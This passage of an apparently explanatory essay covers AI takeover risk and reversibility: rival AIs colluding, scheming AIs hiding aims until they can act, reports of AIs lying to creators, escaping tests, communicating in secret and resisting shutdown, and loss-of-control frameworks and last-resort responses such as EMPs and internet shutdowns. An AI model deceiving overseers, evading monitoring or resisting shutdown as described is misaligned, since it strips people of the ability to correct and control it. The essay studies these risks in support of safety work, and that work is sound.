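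But many of the defenders would probably be AIs as well. People might need a superintelligent security system to stop a superintelligent hacker, and another AI to check work they could not understand themselves. These AIs might be able to take over if they joined forces. Carlsmith suggests relying more on tools that do not pursue goals and on technology that people can verify. People could also stop AIs from communicating in secret, though he thinks this would be difficult with highly superintelligent ones.

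The message board that OpenAI's agents set up in 2026 shows that keeping AIs apart is already hard. But AIs with different developers and aims might find it harder to cooperate than those agents did.

Yudkowsky thinks rival superintelligences would be clever enough to negotiate a deal that benefited all of them, so he doesn't expect them to protect people by keeping one another in check. If none of them cared about humans, he thinks, they would have no reason to spare humanity. He may be overestimating how easily they could trust one another, but relying on them not to reach a deal would be risky.

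AIs could also overwhelm people without agreeing to act together. A war or natural disaster might make it easier to seize power, and many AIs might try at once. One AI's open rebellion might encourage others to join in. If one AI escapes from its developer and another escapes six months later, people may have dealt with the first by then. They would be much less likely to have done so if the escapes were a few days apart.

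### Would a failure be final?

Many alignment failures would not be attempts to take over. An AI might cheat on its tests or pursue a confused version of its instructions, and people could then switch it off and correct the fault. A misaligned AI is much more dangerous if it is scheming, which means hiding its aims until it can act on them. One of the most important disagreements about the risk is therefore how often misaligned AIs would scheme.

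Readers of the 2026 essay asked whether a scheming AI would also have only one try at taking over, and so be likely to fail. The AI would have to carry out a complicated plan that it had never fully rehearsed, against people who would try to shut it down. But when both sides have only one try, as Germany and France did in 1940, we can't predict the winner from the number of tries.

The AI could choose when to act, though, and could wait until it was almost certain to succeed. People might not even know that a critical try had begun. But developers regularly replace their models, so an AI that expected to lose its chance might act too early.

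Failure would also be harder to reverse for people than for AIs. After a failed takeover attempt, another AI could try later unless people made such attempts much harder, but people would have no second chance after a successful one.

### Would people respond to a warning shot?

A failed takeover attempt might be a valuable warning shot, a harmful but survivable failure that prompts people to change course. In *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares explain why they expect little from such warnings.

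They think a superintelligence would not attack until it could win, so any disaster that people survived would probably come from a much weaker AI. People might then learn the wrong lesson. If a terrorist used AI to create a biological weapon, for example, AI developers might argue that the real danger was AI in the wrong hands, and that they had to build better AI quickly to defend against pandemics.

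Leaded petrol offers some support for this, since the industry treated the deaths of 1924 as a problem of factory safety.

Yudkowsky and Soares also expect people to get used to smaller warnings. Around 2010, some people felt sure the world would take notice if an AI was caught lying to its creators or trying to escape. By August 2025, AIs had done both in laboratory tests, and the response was "a collective shrug". Each incident was easy to dismiss because it was rare or happened in an artificial situation, and when a slightly worse one followed, people were already used to such behavior.

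Yudkowsky and Soares think the COVID-19 pandemic shows how poorly people respond even to large shocks. Scientists still disagree about whether the virus escaped from a laboratory. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that even a small chance that it did should have led governments to ban experiments that make viruses more dangerous, especially since few researchers do such work. In August 2025 these experiments were still largely unrestricted worldwide, although the US government seemed inclined to stop paying for them.

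People also have to understand what went wrong. After the Apollo 1 fire, NASA's engineers traced the probable cause to a silver-plated wire with worn insulation, next to a leaky coolant pipe, in a cabin filled with pure oxygen. They could change all three. According to If Anyone Builds It, AI developers typically respond to misbehaviour by retraining the model until the behaviour becomes rare, without learning exactly what caused it.

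Carlsmith is more hopeful because he thinks people might catch AIs attempting to take over and learn from the attempts. Another proposal is to pause development at about human level, where a failure might produce a clever computer virus or a new kind of criminal organisation. People could learn from a failure that serious without being defeated by it. But every leading country would have to join the pause, and somebody would have to judge correctly how much damage such an AI could do.

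Yudkowsky and Soares wrote before the incidents of 2026. OpenAI did respond to those incidents by pausing training, though the pauses were short. The attack on Hugging Face was also a failure to control fairly weak AIs, so people were less likely to mistake it for a problem of terrorists or other bad users.

The ozone hole is a more encouraging precedent, because a decade of research on CFCs had prepared governments to act quickly once scientists reported it. This fits Yudkowsky and Soares's main advice to prepare a response to AI before any clear warning arrives.

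### Could safety work make failure worse?

Early failures are useful warnings, so preventing them might be harmful. The philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne illustrate this in *AI Safety* with a climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet up, she asks an onlooker for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk won't stop her from falling, but it will help her climb high enough for the fall to kill her, so the onlooker should refuse.

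They apply the same reasoning to AI, using four premises:

- A serious safety failure will happen at some point. They define this as an event that directly kills at least 10,000 people.
- The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse people should expect the result to be.
- Safety measures delay the first failure until AI is more powerful.
- People should not do things that they expect to make the world worse.

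These premises imply that people should not try to make AI safer. Cappelen and colleagues present this as a puzzle about which premise to reject, and they find it surprisingly hard to solve. The argument does not apply to safety measures such as sterilising surgical instruments, because clean instruments do not become more dangerous over time.

Optimists might argue that failure isn't certain because safety could improve faster than the danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues reply that every safety measure depends on fallible people, rules and equipment. They also argue that safety requires great precision, while a powerful system can do damage by acting almost at random. Even if AI improved people's ability to prevent harm as much as their ability to cause it, they add, a brief lapse could be disastrous.

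People could also try to limit the damage from a failure, as a net does when a climber falls. Cappelen and colleagues think such measures for AI would have the same weaknesses as other safety measures and could not bring back the dead. But they concede that some measures might both help prevent a failure and reduce the harm if one happens. For example, handles fixed to the rock would help a climber stay up, and she could also grab them as she fell.

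It might be a mistake to consider only the first failure, because people might learn more from a bad failure than from a mild one. Cappelen and colleagues answer that the same reasoning would apply when AI advances again, and that people may not apply the lessons fast enough. AI might also do enough good before the disaster to outweigh it, but they think this is too speculative to rely on.

They also consider a terrorist who plans to destroy a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000 and then a city of 400,000. If only the village can be saved, saving it is clearly right, even though the first attack is then the much larger one on the town. Cappelen and colleagues agree that such cases need careful thought. But nobody can be sure that an AI catastrophe will happen whatever people do, and AI that seemed safe might attract more investment and bring a catastrophe forward.

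The assumption that failure is certain does most of the work here. Let *p*₀ be the chance of a failure without safety work and *h*₀ the harm it would do, and let *p*₁ and *h*₁ be the same quantities with safety work. If people care only about the expected harm from that failure, safety work is worthwhile when:

- *p*₁ × *h*₁ < *p*₀ × *h*₀

If safety work delays a failure until it is ten times worse, the work has to reduce the chance of failure by more than 90% to lower the expected harm. That is demanding, but some safety work might achieve it. If failure is certain either way, *p*₁ and *p*₀ are both 1, and no safety work that delays the failure can meet this standard.

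The argument is most convincing when developers train away the misbehaviour they can see but leave its cause in place, because they lose an early warning and may be no safer later. By contrast, methods that reveal what a model is trying to do let people learn about a fault before it does harm.

### If there are ten critical tries

Passing the first critical try would not necessarily end the danger. Carlsmith notes that developers might go on to build an even more powerful AI, which would also be able to take over. If each try carries an independent 5% risk of disaster, the chance of surviving ten of them is:

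- 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

There would be a 40% chance of disaster by the end, even though each try was fairly safe.

The result changes a lot if the tries are not independent. Suppose people use the same safety method every time, and there is a 5% chance that it doesn't work on superintelligence at all. If it works on the first try, it will work on the rest, so their chance of surviving all ten is 95%. People might also learn from each success. If the risk started at 5% and they halved it after every try, they would have about a 90% chance of surviving all ten.

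People would need to reduce the risk quickly to have a good chance of surviving an unlimited number of tries. If the risk on the *n*th try were 5% ÷ *n*, they would eventually fail, although they would have nearly a 50% chance of surviving the first million tries. If it were 5% ÷ *n*², they would have about a 92% chance of never failing. An aligned superintelligence might help them reduce the risk this fast, so the first try could well be the most dangerous.

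### What evidence would help

Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree about how well lessons from weaker systems will apply to stronger ones, which researchers can partly measure. Before a developer trains a much more capable model, researchers could publish the alignment problems they expect and the safety methods they think will work on them. They could then check how many of the serious problems that appeared were ones they had predicted. The results would be most informative if the researchers did not adjust the methods after seeing the new model.

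OpenAI's long-running model provides a little evidence for each side. Its misbehaviour was a surprise, so the lessons from earlier models were not enough. But after OpenAI built tests from those failures, it found that a model that did better on the tests also behaved better in actual use.

A good record would give only limited reassurance. If researchers correctly predicted every serious problem in ten successive generations of models, they could be 95% confident only that the chance of a surprise was below about 26% per generation. They would need 59 successes in a row to bring that upper bound below 5%, and there may be far fewer generations than that before the first critical try. The calculation also assumes that the critical step is like the earlier ones, which Yudkowsky denies.

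Researchers therefore need to know why a method works as well as how often. For example, they can train a model to have a hidden aim and ask a second team, which hasn't been told the aim, to find it. If the second team could reliably find hidden aims by examining the model's internals, people would not have to rely on the model's good behaviour. The evidence would be stronger if the same technique kept working, unchanged, on much more capable models that were trying to defeat it.

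Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that for deliberately creating problems early to work, researchers would have to foresee all the dangerous ones, reproduce them in weaker systems, and find solutions that still worked in more powerful systems. He doubted that they could do all of this. His doubts will look more reasonable if developers keep meeting serious problems that nobody foresaw, while Christiano's view will look better if such surprises become rarer as models become more capable and researchers can explain why.

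## Could control over AI be regained once lost?

People could probably regain control of an AI that still runs on machines they can find and switch off, as OpenAI did in July 2026. Nobody has a reliable plan for an AI that has spread around the world and resists removal. People could also lose control over decades, without any emergency, by coming to depend on AI too much to withdraw it.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses "loss of control" both for cases where regaining control is "extremely costly" and for cases where it is impossible. People get a second chance only if recovery is possible, as it was for France, which was liberated from German occupation in 1944.

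According to ASIS, an association of security professionals, the International AI Safety Report 2026 found that some experts consider loss of control implausible while others think it likely enough to worry about. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* lists the abilities that could make loss of control possible: evading oversight, carrying out long-term plans and resisting shutdown. The report found too little evidence to tell when or how AI systems might reach that point, according to Computer Weekly.

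### How strong is the evidence?

Most of the evidence comes from tests of the separate abilities and tendencies an AI would need. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 19 studies of eight such properties, including strategic deception, self-preservation and self-replication. Three reviewers judged whether each study measured what it claimed to, whether it covered the whole property, and whether its results would hold outside the laboratory.

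The reviewers rated loss of control "weakly plausible" overall. This rating describes the quality of the evidence and does not mean the risk is low. The evidence was broadest for strategic deception, which several teams had independently observed in tests. Only two studies dealt with self-replication, and their findings conflicted, so the reviewers called that ability "speculative".

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) reported that models were getting better at simplified versions of the tasks self-replication requires, but were unlikely to succeed in real conditions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* treats such results as evidence about "specific component capabilities", not as proof that current systems could cause a full loss of control.

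Uuk and colleagues probably included too many striking results in their review, because they chose studies partly for their influence. But the review covers only models available up to mid-2025, so it omits what AI agents did in 2026. Researchers may also never get better evidence before control is lost. They cannot responsibly let a model escape to see whether anyone could regain control of it, so tests of the most dangerous abilities will always be somewhat artificial.

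### Grading a loss of control

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, grade a loss of control by its severity and its persistence. Severity depends on how many people it harms and how badly, and persistence on how hard it is to interrupt. The researchers, who work at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, placed twelve scenarios from earlier writing on these two scales and drew three categories from them:

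- **Deviation:** The event does some harm but is fairly easy to contain. The damage is too small to count as a national-level event by the US government's economic criteria.
- **Bounded loss of control:** The event does great damage. People can contain it, but with difficulty and perhaps at great cost.
- **Strict loss of control:** The harm is as severe as possible and permanent, as in human extinction.

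By these standards, the attack on Hugging Face was probably a deviation.

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) sorts incidents by the response they call for. If regaining control would be impossible, a response plan is useless, so people have to prevent the loss of control. If regaining control would be possible but extremely costly, they need a plan suited to whether the loss is adversarial or accidental.

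Loss of control can be adversarial, where an AI deliberately undermines human control, or accidental, where control fails because of how AI systems interact or how much people depend on them. For example, many AI systems might compete for electricity or money faster than anyone could intervene.

Gruetzemacher recommends circuit breakers for accidents. These are automatic measures that people set up in advance and can quickly reset, such as the rules that halt stock trading when prices fall too fast. An adversarial AI would adapt to a fixed rule, so he recommends that officials take increasingly drastic steps against it and keep each one in place until they have verified that the danger is over. He divides the measures into three classes:

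| Class | Against an adversarial AI | After an accident |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Monitor more closely, isolate particular systems, use other AI against it | Automatic off-switches, isolated environments, points where a human must approve |
| 1 | Split or shut down networks, deny it computing power, coordinate with other countries | Emergency shutdown orders from regulators, splitting of national networks, emergency limits on computing |
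| 2 | Shut down power and industry, accepting catastrophic damage to prevent something worse | Shutdowns in several countries at once, disconnection of infrastructure across borders |

The two schemes differ most on the worst outcomes. Stix and colleagues illustrate their top grade with extinction and leave out human disempowerment because it is so uncertain. Gruetzemacher counts any permanent loss of control as impossible to recover from, even if everybody survives. His scheme is more useful for judging reversibility because people could live for centuries under a mistake they had no power to correct.

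Gruetzemacher's scheme depends on a diagnosis but doesn't explain how to make it. Sabotage by an AI might look like an accident at first, and officials who treated it as one might restore services too early. He acknowledges that he leaves out detection and verification, and that the boundaries between his classes are vague.

### Containment, then removal

Gruetzemacher divides the response to an incident into two stages. The first, containment, cuts off what the AI runs on, such as data centres, networks and electricity, to stop it from doing more harm. In the second, people have to remove the AI before they restore those services, or it will be able to run again.

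Removal might have to be almost perfect. If an AI has *N* copies and searchers have an independent chance *d* of finding each one, the chance that they find every copy is:

- *d*^*N*

If searchers had a 99.9% chance of finding each of 1,000 copies of an AI, they would have only about a 37% chance of finding them all. A second, equally good and independent search would raise this to 99.9%. In practice, a copy that the first search missed would probably be harder than average for the second to find.

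The search would also have to be quick, because containment itself would do damage. Hospitals, water supplies and food deliveries all depend on the services that officials would have switched off. Gruetzemacher says it would be safer to leave the old equipment disconnected for good and replace it, but he doubts that people would accept the cost unless the damage had already been close to existential.

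He proposes that officials use a class of measures only when the incident threatens roughly as much damage as the measures would cause. They would also have to allow for false alarms and for measures that don't work. Let *p* be the chance that the threat is real, *q* the chance that a shutdown would stop it, *H* the harm the AI would otherwise do and *C* the harm from the shutdown. The shutdown is worthwhile, judged by expected harm, when:

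- *p* × *q* × *H* > *C*

If there is an even chance that the threat is real and a one in five chance that a shutdown would work, a shutdown is worth ordering only if the harm from the AI would be more than ten times the harm from the shutdown. Leaders would find it very hard to give that order on uncertain evidence, and they might wait until it was too late.

### Three last resorts

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), from the research institute RAND, considers three responses that the United States might be able to carry out quickly and alone. The scenario is that an AI has already spread worldwide and threatens the survival of the US government or of humanity.

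The most violent is a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse. A nuclear weapon exploding high above the Earth produces a burst of energy that can damage electronics on the ground. Vermeer estimates that each explosion would affect only about 100,000 square kilometres strongly. The Earth has about 150 million square kilometres of land, so covering a tenth of it would take:

- 15,000,000 ÷ 100,000 = 150 explosions

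Nobody knows how well a nuclear electromagnetic pulse would work against an AI. Ordinary building materials weaken the pulse, and large data centres may be among the better protected targets. The pulse might do more damage to the electricity grid, which could cut off the AI's power but would also cripple the society trying to fight it. Other nuclear states might mistake the explosions for the start of a nuclear war and retaliate. Vermeer concludes that the pulse may not be viable.

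A worldwide internet shutdown could make it harder for an AI to spread and to coordinate its copies. Vermeer examines three ways to cause one: disrupting the system that directs traffic between networks, disabling the servers that translate website names into numerical addresses, and physically disconnecting cables and exchange points. The United States might have most influence over the address system, since nine of the twelve organisations that run its central servers are headquartered there. Physical disconnection would be far harder, because there are more than 1,000 exchange points and over 600 existing or planned undersea cables.

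All these methods would disrupt finance, public safety and other essential services, and would cut off the internet when people most needed it to organise a response. Vermeer doubts that these methods would fully isolate a very capable AI, and even a successful shutdown would only contain it.

His third option is to fight the AI with specialised AI tools. One kind, which he calls "digital vermin", would copy itself widely and use up the computing power that the rogue AI needed. Another would hunt for the rogue AI and delete it. The hunter could use whole data centres, while the rogue AI might have only the machines it could take over.

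These tools would probably do less damage than the other options, and Vermeer considers them more likely to work. But they don't exist yet, and people could lose control of them too. Tighter restrictions on a hunter might also make it less able to defeat an unrestricted opponent. Vermeer compares digital vermin to an invasive pest, and Australia's experience with cane toads shows the risk of releasing one pest to control another.

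He concludes that existing tools are unlikely to be reliable, even in combination, and that governments should concentrate on preventing such a crisis and planning together before one occurs. The study is preliminary and deliberately leaves out local measures, such as cutting power to a data centre, and any attempt to deter or persuade the AI. It gives good reason to doubt that people could regain control at a very late stage, but it doesn't show that they would fail earlier.

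### What officials found missing

RAND also tested how American officials might react. In four two-hour exercises that began in spring 2025, groups of 11 to 14 current and former officials and policy analysts played members of the US National Security Council, the president's main forum for security decisions. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the results.

The players first learned of a huge cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was behind it. After a week of game time, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried it out, were spreading worldwide, and had begun to take over factories.

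The players most wanted to know who was responsible. If China had attacked, they favoured preparing for a wider conflict, perhaps over Taiwan. If a rogue AI had attacked, they needed China's help to shut down networks quickly. They could hardly do both, so a wrong guess in the first week might have ruined their response in the second week. They found some steps that made sense whoever was responsible, such as protecting military communications and isolating data centres that might be compromised.

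The players thought the government lacked several things it would need:

- experts who could quickly analyse an unfamiliar AI model, many of whom work for private companies
- a way to shut down particular machines and infrastructure without shutting down everything
- communications that would still be trustworthy if the AI had compromised ordinary networks
- backup systems for finance, food and health care
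- a private channel to China for discussing rogue AI
- a detailed response plan

They also disagreed about what to tell the public. Some thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines, while others feared civilians would destroy equipment needed for the recovery.

The exercises show what experienced officials felt unprepared for, but not how likely such an attack is or whether the missing tools would stop it. RAND's designers also decided in advance that the AI would spread widely before anyone identified it. The field is also small. Vermeer helped write the report on the exercises, and Gruetzemacher reviewed Vermeer's study before publication.

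Other research has found similar gaps. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) reports no clear thresholds for when an incident should trigger an emergency response. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* compares the safety frameworks of twelve AI developers, and only two of them, xAI and the South Korean company Naver, list loss of control by name. Several others cover related dangers, such as self-replicating AI systems. Meta has since added loss of control to its framework.

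### Gradual disempowerment

People might also lose control without any emergency. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), the AI researcher Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that this could happen even if no AI ever tried to seize power. People would end up "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes" (quoted in Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, 2026).

The argument starts from the observation that powerful institutions serve people partly because they need them. Employers need workers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and a culture needs people to create it and pass it on. This gives people some influence even where the law gives them little. AI could weaken that influence in the following way:

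1. AI becomes cheaper or better than people at more and more jobs. A firm that refuses to use it loses business to firms that do, so managers adopt it even if they dislike where this is leading.
2. Wages make up a smaller share of income. Firms have less reason to produce what ordinary people want, and more reason to serve the owners of AI or other AI-run firms.
3. Governments collect more of their taxes from AI companies and use AI in their offices, police forces and armies. They can then afford to ignore citizens who might once have gone on strike or refused to fight.
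4. AI produces more of the news, entertainment and advice that people rely on, and perhaps much of their companionship. Ideas spread because they suit this system, whether or not they are good for people.
5. These changes reinforce one another. Rich AI companies influence laws, governments protect the industry that funds them, and the culture makes the arrangement seem normal.
6. People forget how to run farms, hospitals and power stations without AI. Switching it off would now cause a disaster, and any country that did so alone would fall behind its rivals.

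People could lose control over AI completely without anything breaking and without anyone being able to say when it happened. Suppose people's share of influence over important decisions fell by 3% each year. They would barely notice the change from year to year, but they would have lost half their influence after about 23 years and nearly four-fifths after 50.

Political scientists have described something similar in some oil-rich countries. A government funded by oil depends less on its citizens' taxes, so it may give them less say. Researchers dispute how strong this effect is, and oil states still need many people to run them.

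Emergency plans are poorly suited to gradual disempowerment. Gruetzemacher classes it as accidental, the type for which he recommends circuit breakers, but it is hard to see what would trip one. Uuk and colleagues exclude slow losses of control from their review, and Stix and colleagues exclude human disempowerment, so the evidence they weigh is of little use for assessing this danger.

### Would people let it happen?

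Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research doubts that people would be disempowered if developers could cheaply make each AI do what its user intends. People could then ask their AI systems where events were heading and have those systems defend their interests. They wouldn't need to understand the whole economy, just as a client can rely on a good lawyer without knowing the law.

This is a strong reply for people who own capable AI or have political power, but it is less reassuring for everyone else, since an AI that serves its owner faithfully may help the owner outcompete them. Good advice also doesn't remove the pressure to compete. Drivers in a traffic jam may all know they would be better off if half of them took the train, but each still gets home sooner by driving. AI could help people negotiate a way out of such situations, though it may not do so fast enough.

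Another objection is that people can keep their rights after they stop being economically useful. Pensioners do little paid work but are among the most influential voters in many democracies. If people still owned companies and elected governments, they could tax AI and share the proceeds. However, pensioners live among workers who expect to grow old themselves, and so have a reason to protect pensioners' rights. No society has tested whether rights would last if almost nobody's work was needed.

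A slow loss of control also gives people time to correct each step, as Carlsmith points out. Governments could protect some jobs, keep humans in charge of courts and armies, or break up companies that became too powerful. Kulveit and colleagues themselves propose measuring human influence, strengthening it, and limiting the influence of AI. Their argument depends on a series of plausible steps that people could interrupt at several points, so it is better as a warning than as a prediction.

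Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people's share of power shrinks, but they may still become richer and healthier, and some might reasonably accept that exchange. But they would have no way to make the institutions providing those benefits continue to do so.

### Harder to withdraw than leaded petrol

Leaded petrol also did harm that was slow and hard to see, and it too became entrenched because each buyer had a good reason to use it. But people depended on it in only one way, and other fuels could do the same job, so nobody had to give up driving.

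People could come to depend on AI in nearly every job at once, and replacing it would require human skill. A refinery can change its fuel within a few years, but training a generation of doctors or engineers takes decades, and longer if nobody is left to teach them.

Countries could also expect to save money by giving up lead, whatever their rivals did. But a country that gave up AI while its rivals kept it might lose markets and military strength to them, which makes the problem more like cutting carbon emissions.

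Most importantly, people never relied on lead to decide what to do about it. Patterson could still measure lead in his own laboratory, and judges could still rule against Ethyl. If courts, regulators and scientists all came to rely on AI to gather and assess evidence, they would be using AI to judge whether they relied on it too much. Even an honest AI might share blind spots with the systems it was judging, and people might no longer be able to check its conclusions.

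### Making an impossible recovery possible

The most practical reason for optimism is that people can decide in advance how hard recovery will be, which Gruetzemacher calls resilience. He argues that people don't have to outwit a superintelligence if they can block its success with physical or mathematical barriers that intelligence alone cannot overcome.

One of his proposals is for robots to stop working unless people regularly renew their authorisation, with the check built into the hardware so that software cannot override it. Another is a manual off-switch for large power stations that no cyberattack can disable. These switches would give people a second way to intervene if the first failed, which the Viking 1 lander lacked.

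Such barriers could stop an AI from gaining a decisive strategic advantage, or at least force it to use riskier methods that people would be more likely to detect. They would not work everywhere. Somebody would have to install them in enough countries and keep them working for decades, and an AI might persuade people to remove them. Gruetzemacher considers resilience politically easier than slowing AI down, but says he does not know which organisation could manage so large a project.

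Resilience can also make a shutdown less damaging. With stores of food and medicine and backup power for hospitals, leaders could disconnect networks without causing a catastrophe. This lowers *C* in the formula above, so they could act on weaker evidence and therefore sooner. These preparations would also help in wars, storms and ordinary cyberattacks, so the money would not be wasted even if no AI ever escaped.

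Stix and colleagues recommend measures that developers and users can take immediately: giving an AI only the access it needs for its task, and considering every action that access makes possible. They think society is very likely to face a loss-of-control threat eventually, because ordinary malfunctions could cause one even if researchers solved alignment. Limiting access would help whether the cause was misalignment or a malfunction. But as AI becomes more useful, firms will be under pressure to give it more access, which may make these limits hardest to maintain when they are most needed.

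Chin and colleagues offer another reason for hope, which is that losing some control is normal. They define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By this definition, individuals and groups have always lost control of some things while keeping control of others, and AI far less capable than superintelligence can already cause such losses. For example, if a shop's automatic ordering system fails, the shop loses control of its stock, but the owner can still order from the supplier by phone.

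Control over AI can be partial. People could keep control of what matters most to them, such as a reliable supply of food, without directing everything an AI does. But in most of the survivable losses on record, somebody could still notice the problem and change the plan. Chin and colleagues include the ability to set new goals among the things people need to be in control. Gradual disempowerment would threaten that ability directly.

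People can preserve their ability to manage without a technology by practising. The US Naval Academy stopped teaching officers to navigate by the stars once satellite navigation had made the skill seem obsolete, then brought the lessons back in 2015, partly out of concern about cyberattacks. This was easy because the US Merchant Marine Academy had never stopped teaching the skill, so some people still knew how to do it.

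## How irreversibility changes the decision to go ahead

The harder a failure would be to undo, the stronger the case for waiting before risking it. But waiting helps only if people learn something in the meantime, and delay can do irreversible harm too. So even people who agree that a failure with superintelligence might be impossible to undo disagree about how soon to build it.

### Betting everything at once

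Alexander made his exception for AI partly because of a rule for gamblers. Suppose a gambler has $1,000 and can bet once a day on a coin toss. If she guesses correctly she doubles her stake, and otherwise she loses it. She is slightly psychic and guesses correctly 75% of the time. Each dollar she stakes brings back $1.50 on average, so she might be tempted to stake everything every day. Her average result after five days would be:

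- $1,000 × 1.5⁵ ≈ $7,594

But she would have any money left only if she guessed correctly five times in a row, and the chance of that is 0.75⁵, or about 24%. In that case she would have $32,000. The other 76% of the time she would have nothing. Staking $1 a day would be very safe, but she could expect to have only $1,002.50 after five days. (Alexander, who warned readers that he is bad at maths, put it at about $1,008.)

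The Kelly rule, which the physicist John Kelly published in 1956, gives a stake between these extremes. If a gambler wins an even-money bet with probability *p* and stakes a fraction *f* of her money each time, the long-run growth rate of her money depends on:

- *p* × ln(1 + *f*) + (1 − *p*) × ln(1 − *f*)

This is highest when *f* = 2*p* − 1, so with a 75% chance of winning she should stake half. Her average result after five days would be $3,052, less than half of what she could expect from staking everything. But even if she lost all five bets, she would have $31.25 left and could go on playing.

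Alexander thinks science and technology are very good bets, which people should take whenever the stake is much less than everything they have. A technology that could destroy the world puts everything at stake. If people tried ten technologies like nuclear power, each as likely to go badly as well, some people would die in accidents and most would be better off. If each of the ten instead had an even chance of killing everyone, the chance of surviving them all would be:

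- (1/2)¹⁰ = 1/1,024

### What the betting argument assumes

Under the Kelly rule, a gambler never stakes everything unless she is certain to win, because ln(1 − *f*) falls without limit as *f*, the fraction she stakes, approaches 1. The rule is equivalent to valuing money by its logarithm, so that going from $1,000 to $2,000 is worth as much as going from $1 million to $2 million, and losing the last dollar is infinitely bad. A gambler who valued every dollar equally should stake everything every time, although she would almost certainly be ruined.

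The rule, if applied strictly to human survival, would forbid any technology with even the slightest chance of killing everyone. Alexander does not go that far. He accepts that the first vaccination carried a tiny risk of creating a germ that killed everyone, and he would find it depressing if people never built AI. The rule also doesn't help people choose when every option carries some risk of extinction. For example, waiting would also be infinitely bad if a nuclear war could wipe people out in the meantime.

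The Kelly rule has another justification that does not depend on how much anyone values money. Over enough bets, a gambler who follows it will almost certainly end up richer than one who always stakes some other fraction. This is a good reason for caution in repeated bets, but it is less relevant to a choice people face only once.

Some of Alexander's readers drew the opposite lesson from the rule. They pointed out that AI research consists of many separate projects, and that people could make a series of small bets and stop if the results were bad. That works as long as people can still stop after each loss.

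The other weakness is that Alexander assumed the odds. If each of the ten technologies had a 1% chance of killing everyone, people would have about a 90% chance of surviving them all. Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, gives three reasons why it is hard to settle the odds for superintelligence by argument:

- If people can describe a route to catastrophe in detail, finding it did not require superhuman intelligence.
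- A sufficiently convincing argument for the danger would probably lead people to prevent it.
- People who can think of a realistic route to extinction are reluctant to publish it.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, objects to treating the chance of an AI disaster as fixed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he argues that the risk depends on how carefully developers train, examine and restrain their models, and that the right choices can make it very small. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replies in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. Amodei is surely right that developers can change the odds, but people deciding whether to go ahead still have to estimate how much risk would remain.

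### The value of keeping a choice open

Economists have another argument for caution, which doesn't depend on infinite losses or logarithms. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that people who look only at average outcomes will make irreversible choices too readily. A government that leaves a valley wild can still build a dam there next year, but it can't restore the valley once it has flooded it. Keeping the choice open is valuable because people may learn something that changes their minds. Economists call this option value.

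Suppose a new technology has an 80% chance of bringing a gain of 100 and a 20% chance of causing a loss of 200. People can go ahead now, or give up 10 to wait and find out which it will be.

| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Act now, when a failure is irreversible | 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 200 | 40 |
| Wait, and act only if the technology will succeed | 0.8 × 100 − 10 | 70 |
| Act now, when people can undo a failure for a total loss of 20 | 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 20 | 76 |

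The chance of failure is 20% whether or not the failure can be undone. If people can undo it easily, they should act at once and fix any problem later. If it is irreversible, waiting is better because it avoids the loss of 200. Acting now still has a positive expected value in that case, so someone who compared it only with doing nothing would go ahead.

This supports Aaronson's advice to release a product and watch for harm when the developer can easily withdraw it, as OpenAI did with the flattering version of GPT-4o. It also shows why the same advice could be wrong for a technology that is no more likely to fail but harder to withdraw.

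### Does waiting teach anything about AI that nobody builds?

The example assumes that waiting always reveals whether the technology will fail. Suppose instead that it reveals a coming failure with probability *d*, and that people go ahead if they find nothing wrong. The expected value of waiting is then:

- 30 + 40 × *d*

Waiting is better than acting now only if *d* is more than 25%. If people learn nothing during the delay, waiting leaves them 10 worse off.

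Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have been of little use because the models of the time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very well. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He considers current models far more informative.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, expects researchers to learn fastest once they have the powerful system itself. They could examine it under controlled conditions, look for ways it might fail, and use it to speed up their own work. He assumes progress would be very rapid for a few weeks or months, then fairly rapid for about a year, after which the easier problems run out. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is therefore to develop the system quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before deploying it.

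He would let test results determine the length of the pause. In one of his models, a system with a 20% chance of causing catastrophe passes each safety test 80% of the time, while one with a 10% chance passes 90% of the time. A few tests can hardly distinguish these two systems, but they can identify one that is almost certain to cause disaster, because it will keep failing. Developers should launch early if the system keeps passing and continue working on it if it keeps failing. Testing helps only if developers are willing to act on a bad result.

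Bostrom's plan depends on developers safely studying the system before launch. He models the risk of catastrophe as starting at launch, but the attack on Hugging Face happened during a test. If the system could escape during testing, building it quickly in order to study it might cause a catastrophe that allows no second attempt.

AI researchers can also learn without building anything more powerful, because they still have much to discover about existing models. Governments could use the time to install off-switches and backup systems, which would help even if researchers learned nothing about alignment.

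### When caution does lasting harm

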